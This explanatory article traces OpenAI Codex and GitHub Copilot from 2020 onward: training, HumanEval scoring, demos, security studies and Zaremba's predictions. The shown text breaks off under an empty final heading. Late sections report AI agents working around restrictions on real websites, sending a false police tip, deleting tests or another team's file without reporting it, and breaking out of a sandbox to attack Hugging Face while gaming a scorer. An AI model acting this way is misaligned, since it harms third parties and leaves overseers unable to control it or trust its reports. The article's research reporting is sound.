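# Wojciech Zaremba, the 2021 launch of OpenAI Codex, and GitHub Copilot

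## How Codex and GitHub Copilot were built, 2020 to July 2021

OpenAI Codex was a language model that turned written instructions into code. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, built it in 2020 and 2021 by further training its general-purpose GPT models on public source code. The first product to use it was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share their work. GitHub opened a limited preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, and OpenAI offered Codex to outside developers that August. OpenAI withdrew the model in March 2023. In 2025 it reused the name for a separate product, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks by itself.

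Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish computer scientist, managed the team behind Codex. He was still finishing a doctorate at New York University when he co-founded OpenAI in late 2015 (Ward, *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI*). He led the company's robotics research until 2020, then took charge of its language and code teams. By early 2023 he was running the team that used people's judgements of model answers to steer how the models behave. Since March 2026 he has been Head of AI Resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The resilience programme, which he described in a June 2026 essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*, funds work on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

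### From GPT-3 to a model for code

A language model starts from a piece of text, called the prompt, and estimates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It adds one, then repeats the step with the longer text. In his 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Zaremba explained that this narrow skill is useful because people can restate many problems as text to complete. If a prompt has an English sentence after the label "EN:" and then "FR:" on the next line, the most likely continuation is a French translation. Programming fits the same pattern because programmers often write a comment describing what the next lines of code do, so the most likely continuation of the comment is the code.

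GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, could program a little without any special training. Zaremba recalled that it could write a function to add two numbers in Python or JavaScript. His team then decided to go "full steam ahead" on a model that would be good at programming, because its members programmed all day. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the same reasoning, that GPT-3's ability was rudimentary, public code was abundant, and a specialised model might do far better.

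That paper, from July 2021, is the main technical account of Codex. Zaremba is the last of its 58 authors, a position usually reserved for a senior researcher in machine-learning papers, while six others share credit as equal first contributors. This fits what he told Fridman, that his friend Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the prolific inventor of the two and that his own talent was assembling teams. But he also had a research interest in the subject. In 2014 he and Sutskever had shown that a neural network could learn to execute simple tasks such as addition.

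Chen and colleagues collected their training data, 179 gigabytes of distinct Python files, from 54 million public software repositories on GitHub in May 2020. They removed files that a machine had probably generated, files with very long lines, and files containing few letters or digits, which left 159 gigabytes. They then took GPT models of various sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and continued training them on this code for 100 billion tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text). Python uses indentation to mark structure, and GPT-3's way of splitting text wasted many tokens on blank space, so the researchers added tokens that each stood for a run of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

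The researchers had expected that starting from GPT-3, which was already trained on English text, would help because users would give Codex instructions in English. It made training faster, but they saw no improvement in the finished model over one trained from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Most of Codex's ability seems to have come from the code and its comments rather than from GPT-3's earlier training.

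Much of the Python on GitHub is settings files, scripts and stored data, which are poor training material for writing functions on request. The researchers therefore made a second version, Codex-S, by training Codex further on functions known to work. About 10,000 problems came from programming-contest and interview-preparation websites. Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects with automatic tests. The researchers ran the tests, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned the records into exercises. They then ran Codex on every exercise 100 times and dropped those it never solved, judging them too vague or too hard.

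### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen and colleagues graded machine-written code by running it. Researchers had usually graded such code by its resemblance to a model answer, which is a poor measure because two programs can look quite different and do the same job, or differ by one character and do different jobs. For their tests, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, by hand. Each problem has the opening line of a function, a description of what it should do, a reference solution, and on average 7.7 tests. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests. The problems had to be new because Codex had trained on GitHub, which already holds answers to most published exercises.

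The 12-billion-parameter Codex's probability of solving a problem on a single try varied widely with the problem's difficulty. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for unscrambling a string whose characters another function had rotated in groups of three.

Because a model's output varies from one try to the next, the score depends on how many tries it gets. The measure pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k programs for a problem passes its tests. The obvious method is to have the model write k programs and look, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues had the model write a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated for each problem:

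pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k programs contains none that work, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. Suppose a model writes five programs, two of them pass, and the user may look at two. There are ten possible pairs, and the three failing programs form three of them, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Using the success rate of 2 in 5 to compute 1 − 0.6² gives 0.64, which is a biased estimate because it in effect allows the same failed program to be chosen twice. The HumanEval score is the average over its 164 problems.

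| Model | One try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-J, an open model trained partly on code | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Chen and colleagues give no exact figure for GPT-3 with 100 tries, saying only that the smaller GPT models stayed near zero. For Codex with 100 tries, they report 72.3% in their table of results and 70.2% in their abstract. GPT-3's ability to write code, which had prompted the project, was too slight to solve any of the test problems in one try. After a year's work, Codex solved more than a quarter of them in one try.

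The right-hand column somewhat overstates the models' practical ability. Even a model with a 0.005 probability of success per try has about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries. But somebody has to pick out the program that works, and the researchers used tests to do this. A programmer who wants a suggestion while typing generally has no tests ready. When the researchers instead took the program to which Codex-S assigned the highest average probability, it was right 44.5% of the time, which is better than a single try but far below 77.5%.

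Later models have surpassed these scores. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Code Llama, an open model, solved 67.8% of HumanEval problems in one try. The test no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged Codex's limits. It had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, more than any programmer sees in a career, but they expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems. On a separate set of competition-level problems, it solved 0.02% on the first try and about 3% when allowed a thousand tries. It struggled particularly with long instructions. The researchers built artificial tasks by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lower case and then deleting every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas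 a person who can chain two such steps can chain ten. Codex also confused which operation applied to which variable. When told to subtract 4 from both x and w, it subtracted 4 only from x.

### The risks the paper named

Much of the paper is about what might go wrong, starting with over-reliance. Codex could produce code that looked right but didn't do what the user wanted, and beginners would be the least likely to notice. The researchers added that staying vigilant might get harder as the models improved. This is plausible, since users get little practice catching errors when a tool is seldom wrong.

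OpenAI's researchers tested how often Codex wrote insecure code by asking models of several sizes to set up two common kinds of encryption. They collected about 30,000 samples and counted a sample as clearly insecure if it used a key shorter than 2,048 bits for one kind, or an outdated mode of operation for the other. A significant fraction were clearly insecure, and larger models were not reliably better. Code that passed the test could still be unsafe in other ways. The researchers were less worried about deliberate misuse, and judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malicious software.

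The researchers called their discussion of jobs highly preliminary. Codex might make software somewhat cheaper to produce, but engineers also spend time conferring with colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading old systems. Even with a perfectly accurate model, somebody would still have to state precisely what was wanted and check the result. Better tools in future might displace some programmers, or might just make them more efficient. The researchers also raised the possibility that the tools would produce more code of lower quality, so that the time saved in writing it would be spent on reviewing and testing.

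Chen and colleagues also tested Codex for misalignment, which they defined as being able to do what the user wants but doing something else. They distinguished this from incompetence, where a system lacks the ability. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count, that lets the code run without an error but gives a wrong answer. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The examples were correct in one condition and contained the bugs in another. In some runs they also added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained mistakes.

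Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. The instruction narrowed the gap slightly but didn't close it, and the gap was wider for larger models. This happened because Codex had learned to continue a file the way such files usually continue, and on GitHub careless code tends to be followed by more careless code. Larger models are better at picking up that pattern, so this evidence suggests that making the model bigger would not have fixed the problem.

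This behaviour counts as misalignment only if the model could give the better answer and could tell when the user wanted it. Codex met the first condition, since it made fewer mistakes on the same problems when the examples were sound. The extra mistakes might instead have come from strange prompts temporarily confusing the model, but the researchers thought this unlikely to explain much, because GitHub is full of bugs like the ones they had planted. For the second condition, they did not test whether Codex could tell the two situations apart. The label "misaligned" therefore depends on their reasonable assumption that a little extra training would teach it to recognise the instruction.

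Their proposed remedies included cleaner training data and further training on people's judgements of whether the code was correct and helpful. By 2023, Zaremba's team at OpenAI was working on the second method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### The making of GitHub Copilot

Thomas Dohmke, who became GitHub's chief executive after the preview, gave the company's account of how the work began in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* (2024). In June 2020, during lockdown, GitHub staff with early access to GPT-3 watched on a video call as a colleague, Oege de Moor, typed requests into it. They were surprised that it produced code in correct syntax, tried other languages, and also found flaws. This account is compatible with Zaremba's, in which OpenAI noticed the ability for itself. OpenAI had probably started before that call, since Chen and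 colleagues date their collection of GitHub code to May 2020.

OpenAI then trained the model, while GitHub built the product around it, at first with a handful of people. GitHub's senior engineers also contributed programming exercises for testing the model, and Microsoft supplied the computing power. Dohmke said that GitHub gave OpenAI no privileged access to code and that OpenAI used the public repositories, as others could. By August 2020 a tuned model was solving 92% of the exercises and 52% of a set of functions taken from real open-source projects, where the descriptions were less complete. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 28.8% on HumanEval a year later, because the problems were different and Dohmke did not say how many tries the model had. GitHub concluded from the results that the model could become a product. Its own engineers began using the tool in early 2021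 and liked it.

The Copilot preview of 29 June 2021 was an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. GitHub (2021) announced an "AI pair programmer" that read the code a user was working on and suggested whole lines or entire functions as the user typed. It worked best in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. The user could accept, change or ignore a suggestion. Copilot did not run the code or check that it worked, which is the main difference between this version and later coding agents. The preview had limited places. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote that day that hundreds of developers inside the company were already using it daily and that a paid version might follow, as Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported. Copilot used a separate production version of Codex, so the HumanEval scores are only a rough guide to what it could do.

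On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Zaremba spoke about Copilot as a user as well as a manager. He said earlier tools could complete a few characters or perhaps a line, whereas Copilot could write ten lines from a comment. He had largely stopped searching the web for code, because search results were written for other people's problems and Copilot took account of the libraries and variables already in his file. When he asked it to smooth some data, for example, it used a suitable function he had not known about from NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work.

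It is a good advertisement, and it also shows how the over-reliance that his co-authors warned of could arise. Someone who has never heard of a function would struggle to judge whether it is the right one. Zaremba could read and test the result, but a beginner might have accepted it without checking. He regarded Copilot as only one of many products that Codex could support, and in August OpenAI demonstrated some others.

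## The August 2021 demonstration and the release of the Codex API

On 10 August 2021 OpenAI demonstrated Codex in a livestream of about half an hour and opened the model to outside developers. Copilot already completed code as programmers typed. OpenAI meant the livestream to show a broader use, in which a computer carries out instructions a person gives in plain English.

Two accounts of the stream, The Next Web's *OpenAI's system for translating plain English into code looks impressive* (2021) and *Here's How OpenAI Codex Will Revolutionize Programming (and the World)*, name Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever. Neither attributes any part of the demonstration to Zaremba, but he and Brockman gave a separate online demonstration to James Vincent of the news site The Verge, who described it on launch day in *OpenAI can translate English into code with its new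 machine learning software Codex* (2021). Zaremba also co-signed the written announcement and explained the thinking behind the release on Lex Fridman's podcast later that month.

### The livestream

Every part of the demonstration used the same loop. A presenter typed an instruction, and the software added it to a text containing the earlier instructions and code. Codex continued the text with new code, the computer ran it, and the presenter looked at the result before typing the next instruction. According to Video Highlight's *OpenAI Codex Live Demo*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the text began with worked examples of instructions and their code, one for Python and two for JavaScript, and Codex continued the pattern.

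The presenters first asked Codex to say "Hello World", the phrase that beginners traditionally make a computer print. They then asked it to say it "with feeling", and then "Even louder please". Codex added exclamation marks and then switched to capitals. The last request makes no sense alone, but the earlier ones were still in the text, which gave the model the context to work out what should be louder.

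When the presenters asked for the phrase five times, Codex multiplied the text, which in Python repeats it. This was the first result that wasn't quite what they wanted, so they looked at the code and changed it to use a loop. They then had Codex write a web page with the message and start a server to deliver it to a browser, and they opened the page.

Next they told Codex to look up the price of Bitcoin, gave it a short description of a command for sending email, and asked it to send the greeting and the price to all the viewers who had signed up during the stream. The command used Mailchimp, a mass-email service, and 1,472 messages went out. OpenAI's staff had already written a small program around Mailchimp's API, with the access key in place, so Codex only had to use one simple command correctly. *Here's How OpenAI Codex Will Revolutionize Programming* is therefore too generous when it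 credits Codex with learning the API from two sentences. The ability is still useful, because Codex had never seen that command before.

The longest part of the demonstration was building a JavaScript game in which a person dodges a falling boulder, which took about twelve minutes. The presenters specified some sizes and positions exactly and left others vague. When they typed "Now make it controllable with the left and right arrow keys", Codex wrote code that moved the figure 10 pixels at each press. When they asked for the boulder to be small, Codex shrank it to a sensible size. Codex had access only to the text, not to the screen.

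Several things went wrong:

- The figure could walk off the edge of the screen, so the presenters asked for a constant check that would put it back.
- The picture flickered until they had the scroll bars turned off.
- Codex failed at first to make the boulder fall and reappear at the top. The presenters tried again and reworded the instruction, and then it worked.
- Codex wrote a function that cleared the screen and told the player "you got squashed", but nothing called it when the boulder hit. The presenters had to ask for that connection separately.

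Codex wrote the code quickly, but the presenters tested the game, noticed each of these faults, kept track of what was still missing, and decided what to ask for next. They could see at once whether a boulder was falling. Someone using the same process to calculate a tax bill would have found mistakes much harder to spot.

In the last part of the demonstration, the presenters connected Codex to Microsoft Word. They gave it a reference to Word's API and added speech recognition to turn spoken commands into text. Codex then translated the text into JavaScript that changed the document. One command removed the spaces at the start of lines, and another made every fifth line bold. Brockman told viewers that GPT-3 could only talk back, so its effects were confined to the user's mind, whereas Codex could "act in the computer world on your behalf".

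Zaremba made the practical case for this on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Software companies normally have to add a button for each new thing a program can do. With Codex, a user could ask a calendar for an appointment next week after 2 pm, and the model would write the code for that one request. He said his phone's keyboard was too small for editing Word documents, but he would edit them there if he could tell the phone to enlarge a heading or move a paragraph.

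### The announcement and its terms

Zaremba and Brockman signed the announcement that OpenAI (2021) published the same day. It offered an improved version of Codex through OpenAI's API in a private beta, a trial open only to people the company admitted. ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool* reports that the waiting-list form asked for a name, an email address, a GitHub profile and a description of what the applicant wanted to build. Access was free "during the initial period". OpenAI promised to review applications and expand access gradually, as it had with GPT-3.

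The announcement divided programming into two activities: breaking a problem into simpler problems and matching those to existing code. Zaremba and Brockman called the second "probably the least fun part of programming" and said it was what Codex did best. They also reported using the model to translate programs between languages, explain code and reorganise it, but cautioned that results might vary.

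The main technical gain they named was a longer memory. Codex could take into account 14 kilobytes of Python, or a few hundred lines, compared with 4 kilobytes for GPT-3. *How good is Codex?*, a review on iter.ca by a programmer with early access, gives the limit as 4,096 tokens, shared between the prompt and the model's answer. The special tokens for runs of spaces probably account for part of the gain. But a few hundred lines is a small part of most commercial software, and Codex had no access to the rest of a project unless the user pasted it in.

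Press coverage also reported that Codex had improved from completing 27% of requests to 37%. These figures are probably test scores. Chen and colleagues had found that, with one try at each HumanEval problem, Codex solved 28.8% and Codex-S, a version with extra training on working functions, solved 37.7%. A copy of Wikipedia's article *OpenAI Codex (language model)* describes the 37% both as a share of requests and as a share of the tasks in OpenAI's evaluation set. The lower figures, 27% and 28.8%, don't match exactly, perhaps because the version OpenAI put into products differed from the one in the paper.

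HumanEval problems are short and clearly worded, and they come with tests. People's requests are often vague, and they may depend on code the model can't see. A score of 37% on HumanEval therefore doesn't measure how often Codex will do what users ask. The API had also only just opened, so OpenAI had no record of outside developers' API requests to calculate that rate from.

The Codex API was still in its free trial, after more than a year, when OpenAI withdrew it in March 2023 with three days' notice. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this a strategic misstep that shook developers' confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on.

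### The contest of 12 August

Two days after the livestream, OpenAI held an online contest with five Python problems. Contestants could ask Codex for help, and Codex also competed on its own. The first 500 finishers won a T-shirt.

The problems were easy by the standards of programming contests. *Open AI Codex Challenge* (2021), written by the contestant who placed 463rd, lists all five. The first was to find the number of days between the earliest and latest entries in a table. The second was to count the lines that must be added and deleted to turn one file into another. The third was to decode a compressed message, the fourth was to list everything a Python program imports from other files, and the fifth was a puzzle about permutations.

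*OpenAI Codex First Impressions*, a contestant's post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Codex finished 96th among the about 830 entrants, Codex included, who solved all five problems, ahead of roughly 88% of them. The ranking is poor evidence of skill, though. OpenAI's servers were overloaded, and the LessWrong contestant needed 50 minutes for the first problem. The reviewer at iter.ca came 75th and attributed this mostly to working out the best moments to reload the page. Data Science Central's *Open AI Codex Challenge Seen By the Participants*, by a team from the software company Serokell, adds that the contest ranked people by when they finished rather than how long they took, so anyone who started late fell behind.

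OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts Codex could make at each problem before submitting an answer. Repeated attempts would have greatly improved its results, as they did on HumanEval.

The contestants' experience of using Codex is more informative. On the fourth problem, the 463rd-placed contestant asked it for a list of import paths, and it produced a working answer using a library the contestant had never heard of. On the second problem, long, complicated instructions led only to delays of 10 to 15 minutes, and the contestant solved it by reading the documentation. Serokell's team found that Codex left out brackets and, on the date problem, tried to do arithmetic on dates without first converting them from text. The team concluded that people who couldn't program would be unable to use Codex because they couldn't fix such errors. That is a fair objection to the livestream, where experts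 who knew the model well gave the instructions.

### Zaremba's case for gradual release

On the podcast, which came out on 29 August, Zaremba defended releasing models in small steps, which he called "iterative deployment". He argued that the people who build a model see some of its abilities but don't fully understand what it can do, so one of their best options is to let others probe it. In his view, a company should therefore release "slightly better versions" for people to try and criticise, so that serious faults come to light early.

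Zaremba also thought that waiting was dangerous. If a company keeps improving a system in private, a gap opens between what the system can do and what the world is used to, and releasing it then might have a "random chaotic impact". He was talking about AI in general, including the prospect of systems as capable as people, which he said worried him too.

He did not think every use should start at once. He would not begin by having Codex control a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an AI therapist to work alongside humans at first. In discussing self-driving cars, he described a process in which people correct the mistakes a system makes in use, the corrections become training data, and the system gets closer to making no mistakes.

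The history of GPT-3 partly supports the argument. Sharif Shameem, a developer outside OpenAI, was among the first to show the public that GPT-3 could write code. But OpenAI had begun collecting code before GPT-3 reached outside users, so it probably didn't need them to point out this particular ability.

The claim about sudden shocks is harder to test, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept Codex private until 2023. Small steps also help only if people have time to react between them, and a company that releases a slightly better model every few weeks can change the world about as fast as one that releases a much better model once a year. The claim that outsiders find faults is easier to test, because researchers began studying Copilot within weeks of its preview.

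### Security faults and repairs

The reviewer at iter.ca found a typical fault using a few lines of PHP, a language for websites. When asked to add a visitor's name to a database, Codex put the name directly into the database command. This allows SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types part of a command instead of a name and the database runs it. When the reviewer added the word "safely" to the request, Codex kept the name separate from the command, which removed the weakness.

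The example fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Codex tended to match the quality of the code around it. Codex wrote the safer version only when the prompt called for it. Even that version had another security flaw, because it printed the visitor's name on the page without checking it. This allows cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a page to run their code in somebody else's browser. A beginner who asked for safe code would have had little reason to suspect the flaw.

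In August 2021, less than two months after the Copilot preview began, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues released *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which measured how often Copilot wrote vulnerable code. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and had Copilot complete each one up to 25 times, which produced 1,689 usable programs. They checked these with an automatic analysis tool and by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable. About 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable.

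The 40% figure applies only to situations the researchers chose because a security mistake was possible. Much ordinary code offers no such opportunity, so the figure is not the share of all Copilot code that was insecure. It shows that Copilot often produced insecure code when security was at stake. OpenAI had already warned of insecure code in its own paper, but had tested for it with only two encryption tasks. The outside researchers measured the problem across many more kinds of weakness. Zaremba's argument implied that outsiders would make this kind of contribution.

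Fixing these weaknesses has taken longer. In February 2023 GitHub added a filter to Copilot that blocked some common insecure patterns, including SQL injection. Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) then repeated the Python part of the experiment with a newer version of Copilot in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*. The share of vulnerable programs had fallen from about 37% to 27%, but those programs still had weaknesses that researchers had publicly described two years earlier.

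Later studies found that the problem extended well beyond Copilot. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 language models on 80 coding tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, and 45% of the results contained a known kind of vulnerability. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but it was not much safer. The models avoided SQL injection in about 80% of cases but cross-site scripting in only 14%. Both weaknesses were in the PHP example from 2021, and the models had become much better at avoiding only SQL injection.

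Coding agents, which can run and correct their own programs, had the same problem. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks from real projects on which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. One agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The tasks were chosen because they were hard to do securely, and stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are a poor guide to the average program written today. But they do show that four years of public warnings had not made secure code the default.

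One likely reason is that developers can measure whether code works much more easily than whether it is safe. HumanEval's tests, for example, check that a function gives the right answer, and a program with a security hole can pass all of them. The steady repair Zaremba described depends on someone turning each reported fault into training data or a test. The incentive to do that is weaker for security holes, which may go unnoticed for years, than for code that doesn't run, which customers notice at once.

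### The dispute over public code

Some critics objected to how OpenAI had made Codex. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021) reported that the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users may study, change and share, was among the organisations angry about the technology. Much of the code on GitHub carries a licence that lets others reuse it on certain conditions, such as naming the author. Copilot could sometimes reproduce passages of this code without the author's name or the licence. Codex could also make up attributions and licences. In one of iter.ca's tests, it credited a short script to a named author and gave the script a licence and a date of 2010.

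In November 2022 anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. In *Doe v. GitHub* they argued that Copilot broke the terms of open-source licences and violated a part of US copyright law that forbids removing information about a work's author and licence. By then GitHub had added an optional filter to block suggestions that matched public code.

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the copyright-information claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let the claim about broken licences continue. He then allowed the programmers to appeal immediately over whether the law requires an identical copy, and paused the rest of the case while the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals considered that question.

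Gradual release could do little for these programmers. It lets outsiders criticise a model's output, and GitHub added its filter in response to such criticism. But OpenAI had collected the programmers' code in May 2020, more than a year before they could try Copilot or object to it.

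## Zaremba's technical predictions and the coding agents that followed, 2021 to 2026

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2021, Zaremba said he thought people would use models like Codex to control ordinary software in plain language, and that the models could improve by running the code they wrote. He also hoped to build a system that took minutes to answer and gave answers good enough to justify the delay. Codex was still far from this in 2021, since it completed text quickly and had no access to the results of running its code.

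### Controlling software in plain language

Popular programs such as Google Calendar and Microsoft Word already have APIs, so a model that writes code can operate them. Zaremba compared this with the promise of Siri and Alexa. Programmers had to build each of those assistants' abilities in advance, he said, whereas Codex could learn a program's API "on the fly" and turn a request into the right commands. Fridman added Photoshop and Premiere, Adobe's image and video editors, as examples.

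The goal was not new. Apple and Amazon had been selling voice assistants for years, and Brockman had made a similar case earlier that month, when OpenAI demonstrated Codex with Word and Mailchimp. The newer idea was for developers to give one general model a description of an API and let it write the commands. Zaremba explained this idea clearly, but it came from OpenAI's Codex effort as a whole.

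Coding agents now routinely edit files, run commands and call other programs' APIs. In November 2024 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing a program's functions to a model. The Codex agent uses it to work with the design program Figma, for example. The format reduces the need for hand-made connections like the one OpenAI's staff had prepared for Mailchimp.

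Zaremba's argument covered only software with an API. In October 2024 Anthropic released an agent that did not need one, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. These agents worked from screenshots and sent mouse clicks and keystrokes, so they could use almost any website, including sites not designed for agents.

Mistakes by coding agents can also do more harm. A bad suggestion from the first Copilot did nothing until a programmer accepted it, but an agent's mistake can affect strangers before anyone has looked at it. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal work, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

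In *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Fortune described one case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests it did not trust instructions alone to keep the models within bounds.

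Zaremba's caution that a nuclear power plant was not "step one" was sensible advice about where to begin, because somebody has to decide to connect a model to a power plant. The advice is less useful for an agent with a web browser, which can reach thousands of systems that nobody chose to connect. Such an agent may cause harm even if it starts with a harmless task.

### Learning from code that runs

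Zaremba thought code had an advantage over ordinary text as training data. When a language model makes something up, it usually takes a person to notice that it makes no sense. Programs offer "one extra lever" because a computer can run them and show what they do, so developers could partly automate improving the model. The published transcript does not label its speakers, but Fridman then seems to have brought up automated tests. The replies suggest it was Zaremba who soon afterwards proposed that a model might write tests for its own code and use the results to keep improving.

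Parts of this idea were already familiar at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues, including Zaremba, had used tests to grade Codex and to select the exercises for Codex-S. But Codex-S still learned by imitating working programs. Zaremba was describing a further step, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Zaremba knew this method well because his robotics team had used it to train a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

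Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The training could go like this:

1. The model writes four programs. Program A starts with a "largest so far" of 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a bigger number. Program B returns the last number in the list. Program C sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the last number. Program D uses Python's built-in function for finding a maximum.
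2. A computer runs each program on three tests. The list 3, 7, 2 should give 7, the list containing only 5 should give 5, and the list −4, −1 should give −1. B fails the first test. A fails the last one, because it returns 0. C and D pass all three.
3. C and D each earn a reward of 1, while A and B earn 0. The average is 0.5.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the model becomes more likely to write C and D for this task and less likely to write A and B.
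5. The process repeats with many thousands of other tasks.

In a simple version of the method, the adjustment in step 4 is:

change in parameters ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(programᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for program i, r̄ is the average reward, and p(programᵢ) is the probability that the model would write that program. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The update pushes the parameters toward making C and D more likely, because their rewards are 0.5 above average, and A and B less likely, because theirs are 0.5 below. If all four programs passed or all four failed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so the tasks have to be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

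Nobody has to supply a correct program, only the tests. The model can therefore learn solutions that no programmer showed it.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train codex-1, the model behind the Codex agent it launched in May 2025. At the launch, recorded in OpenAI's *Future of Software Engineering with Codex*, staff said they had trained the model on complete jobs, from writing code to running tests, and had checked the results with tests and style rules. They then gave the agent a user's complaint that a command failed on file names with special characters. The agent reproduced the error with a short script, fixed the code, and wrote and ran a test to confirm the fix. One presenter estimated that the job would have taken a person at least 30 minutes.

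This is close to what Zaremba had imagined. The staff added that the agent's habit of printing out values to trace a fault, as programmers do, had emerged from the training. The agent had picked it up because it helped get the tests to pass.

### Passing the test without doing the job

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. If the tests had left out the list of negative numbers, program A would have passed, and training would have reinforced its mistake. A program could also earn the full reward by recognising the three test lists and returning stored answers, even if it gave nonsense for every other list. An agent that can edit files could delete a failing test.

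Researchers call this reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan measured it for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in early December 2026. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

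| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real, and they are encouraging because they suggest developers can greatly reduce the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures come from a limited set of scenarios, so they do not measure how often models cheat in everyday use.

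Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved tasks using information they were not meant to have, including on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models repair real software. Chen and colleagues had adopted running code as a better way to grade it, but this method is less trustworthy when the model can look for ways around the tests.

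In July 2026 this happened on a much larger scale. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Having models write their own tests does not remove the weakness. A model that misunderstands a request may repeat the error in both the code and the test, and a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write easy ones. Relying on tests works best when they come from a source other than the model and cover most of what matters.

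Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly than programs. When Fridman asked for a good test of machine intelligence, Zaremba said that it would be "quite impressive" if a machine could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came through Claude and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes Lean's check covers every case, provided that the statement in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong about some other input, and few software projects have a specification as exact as a statement in Lean.

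### Answers worth waiting for

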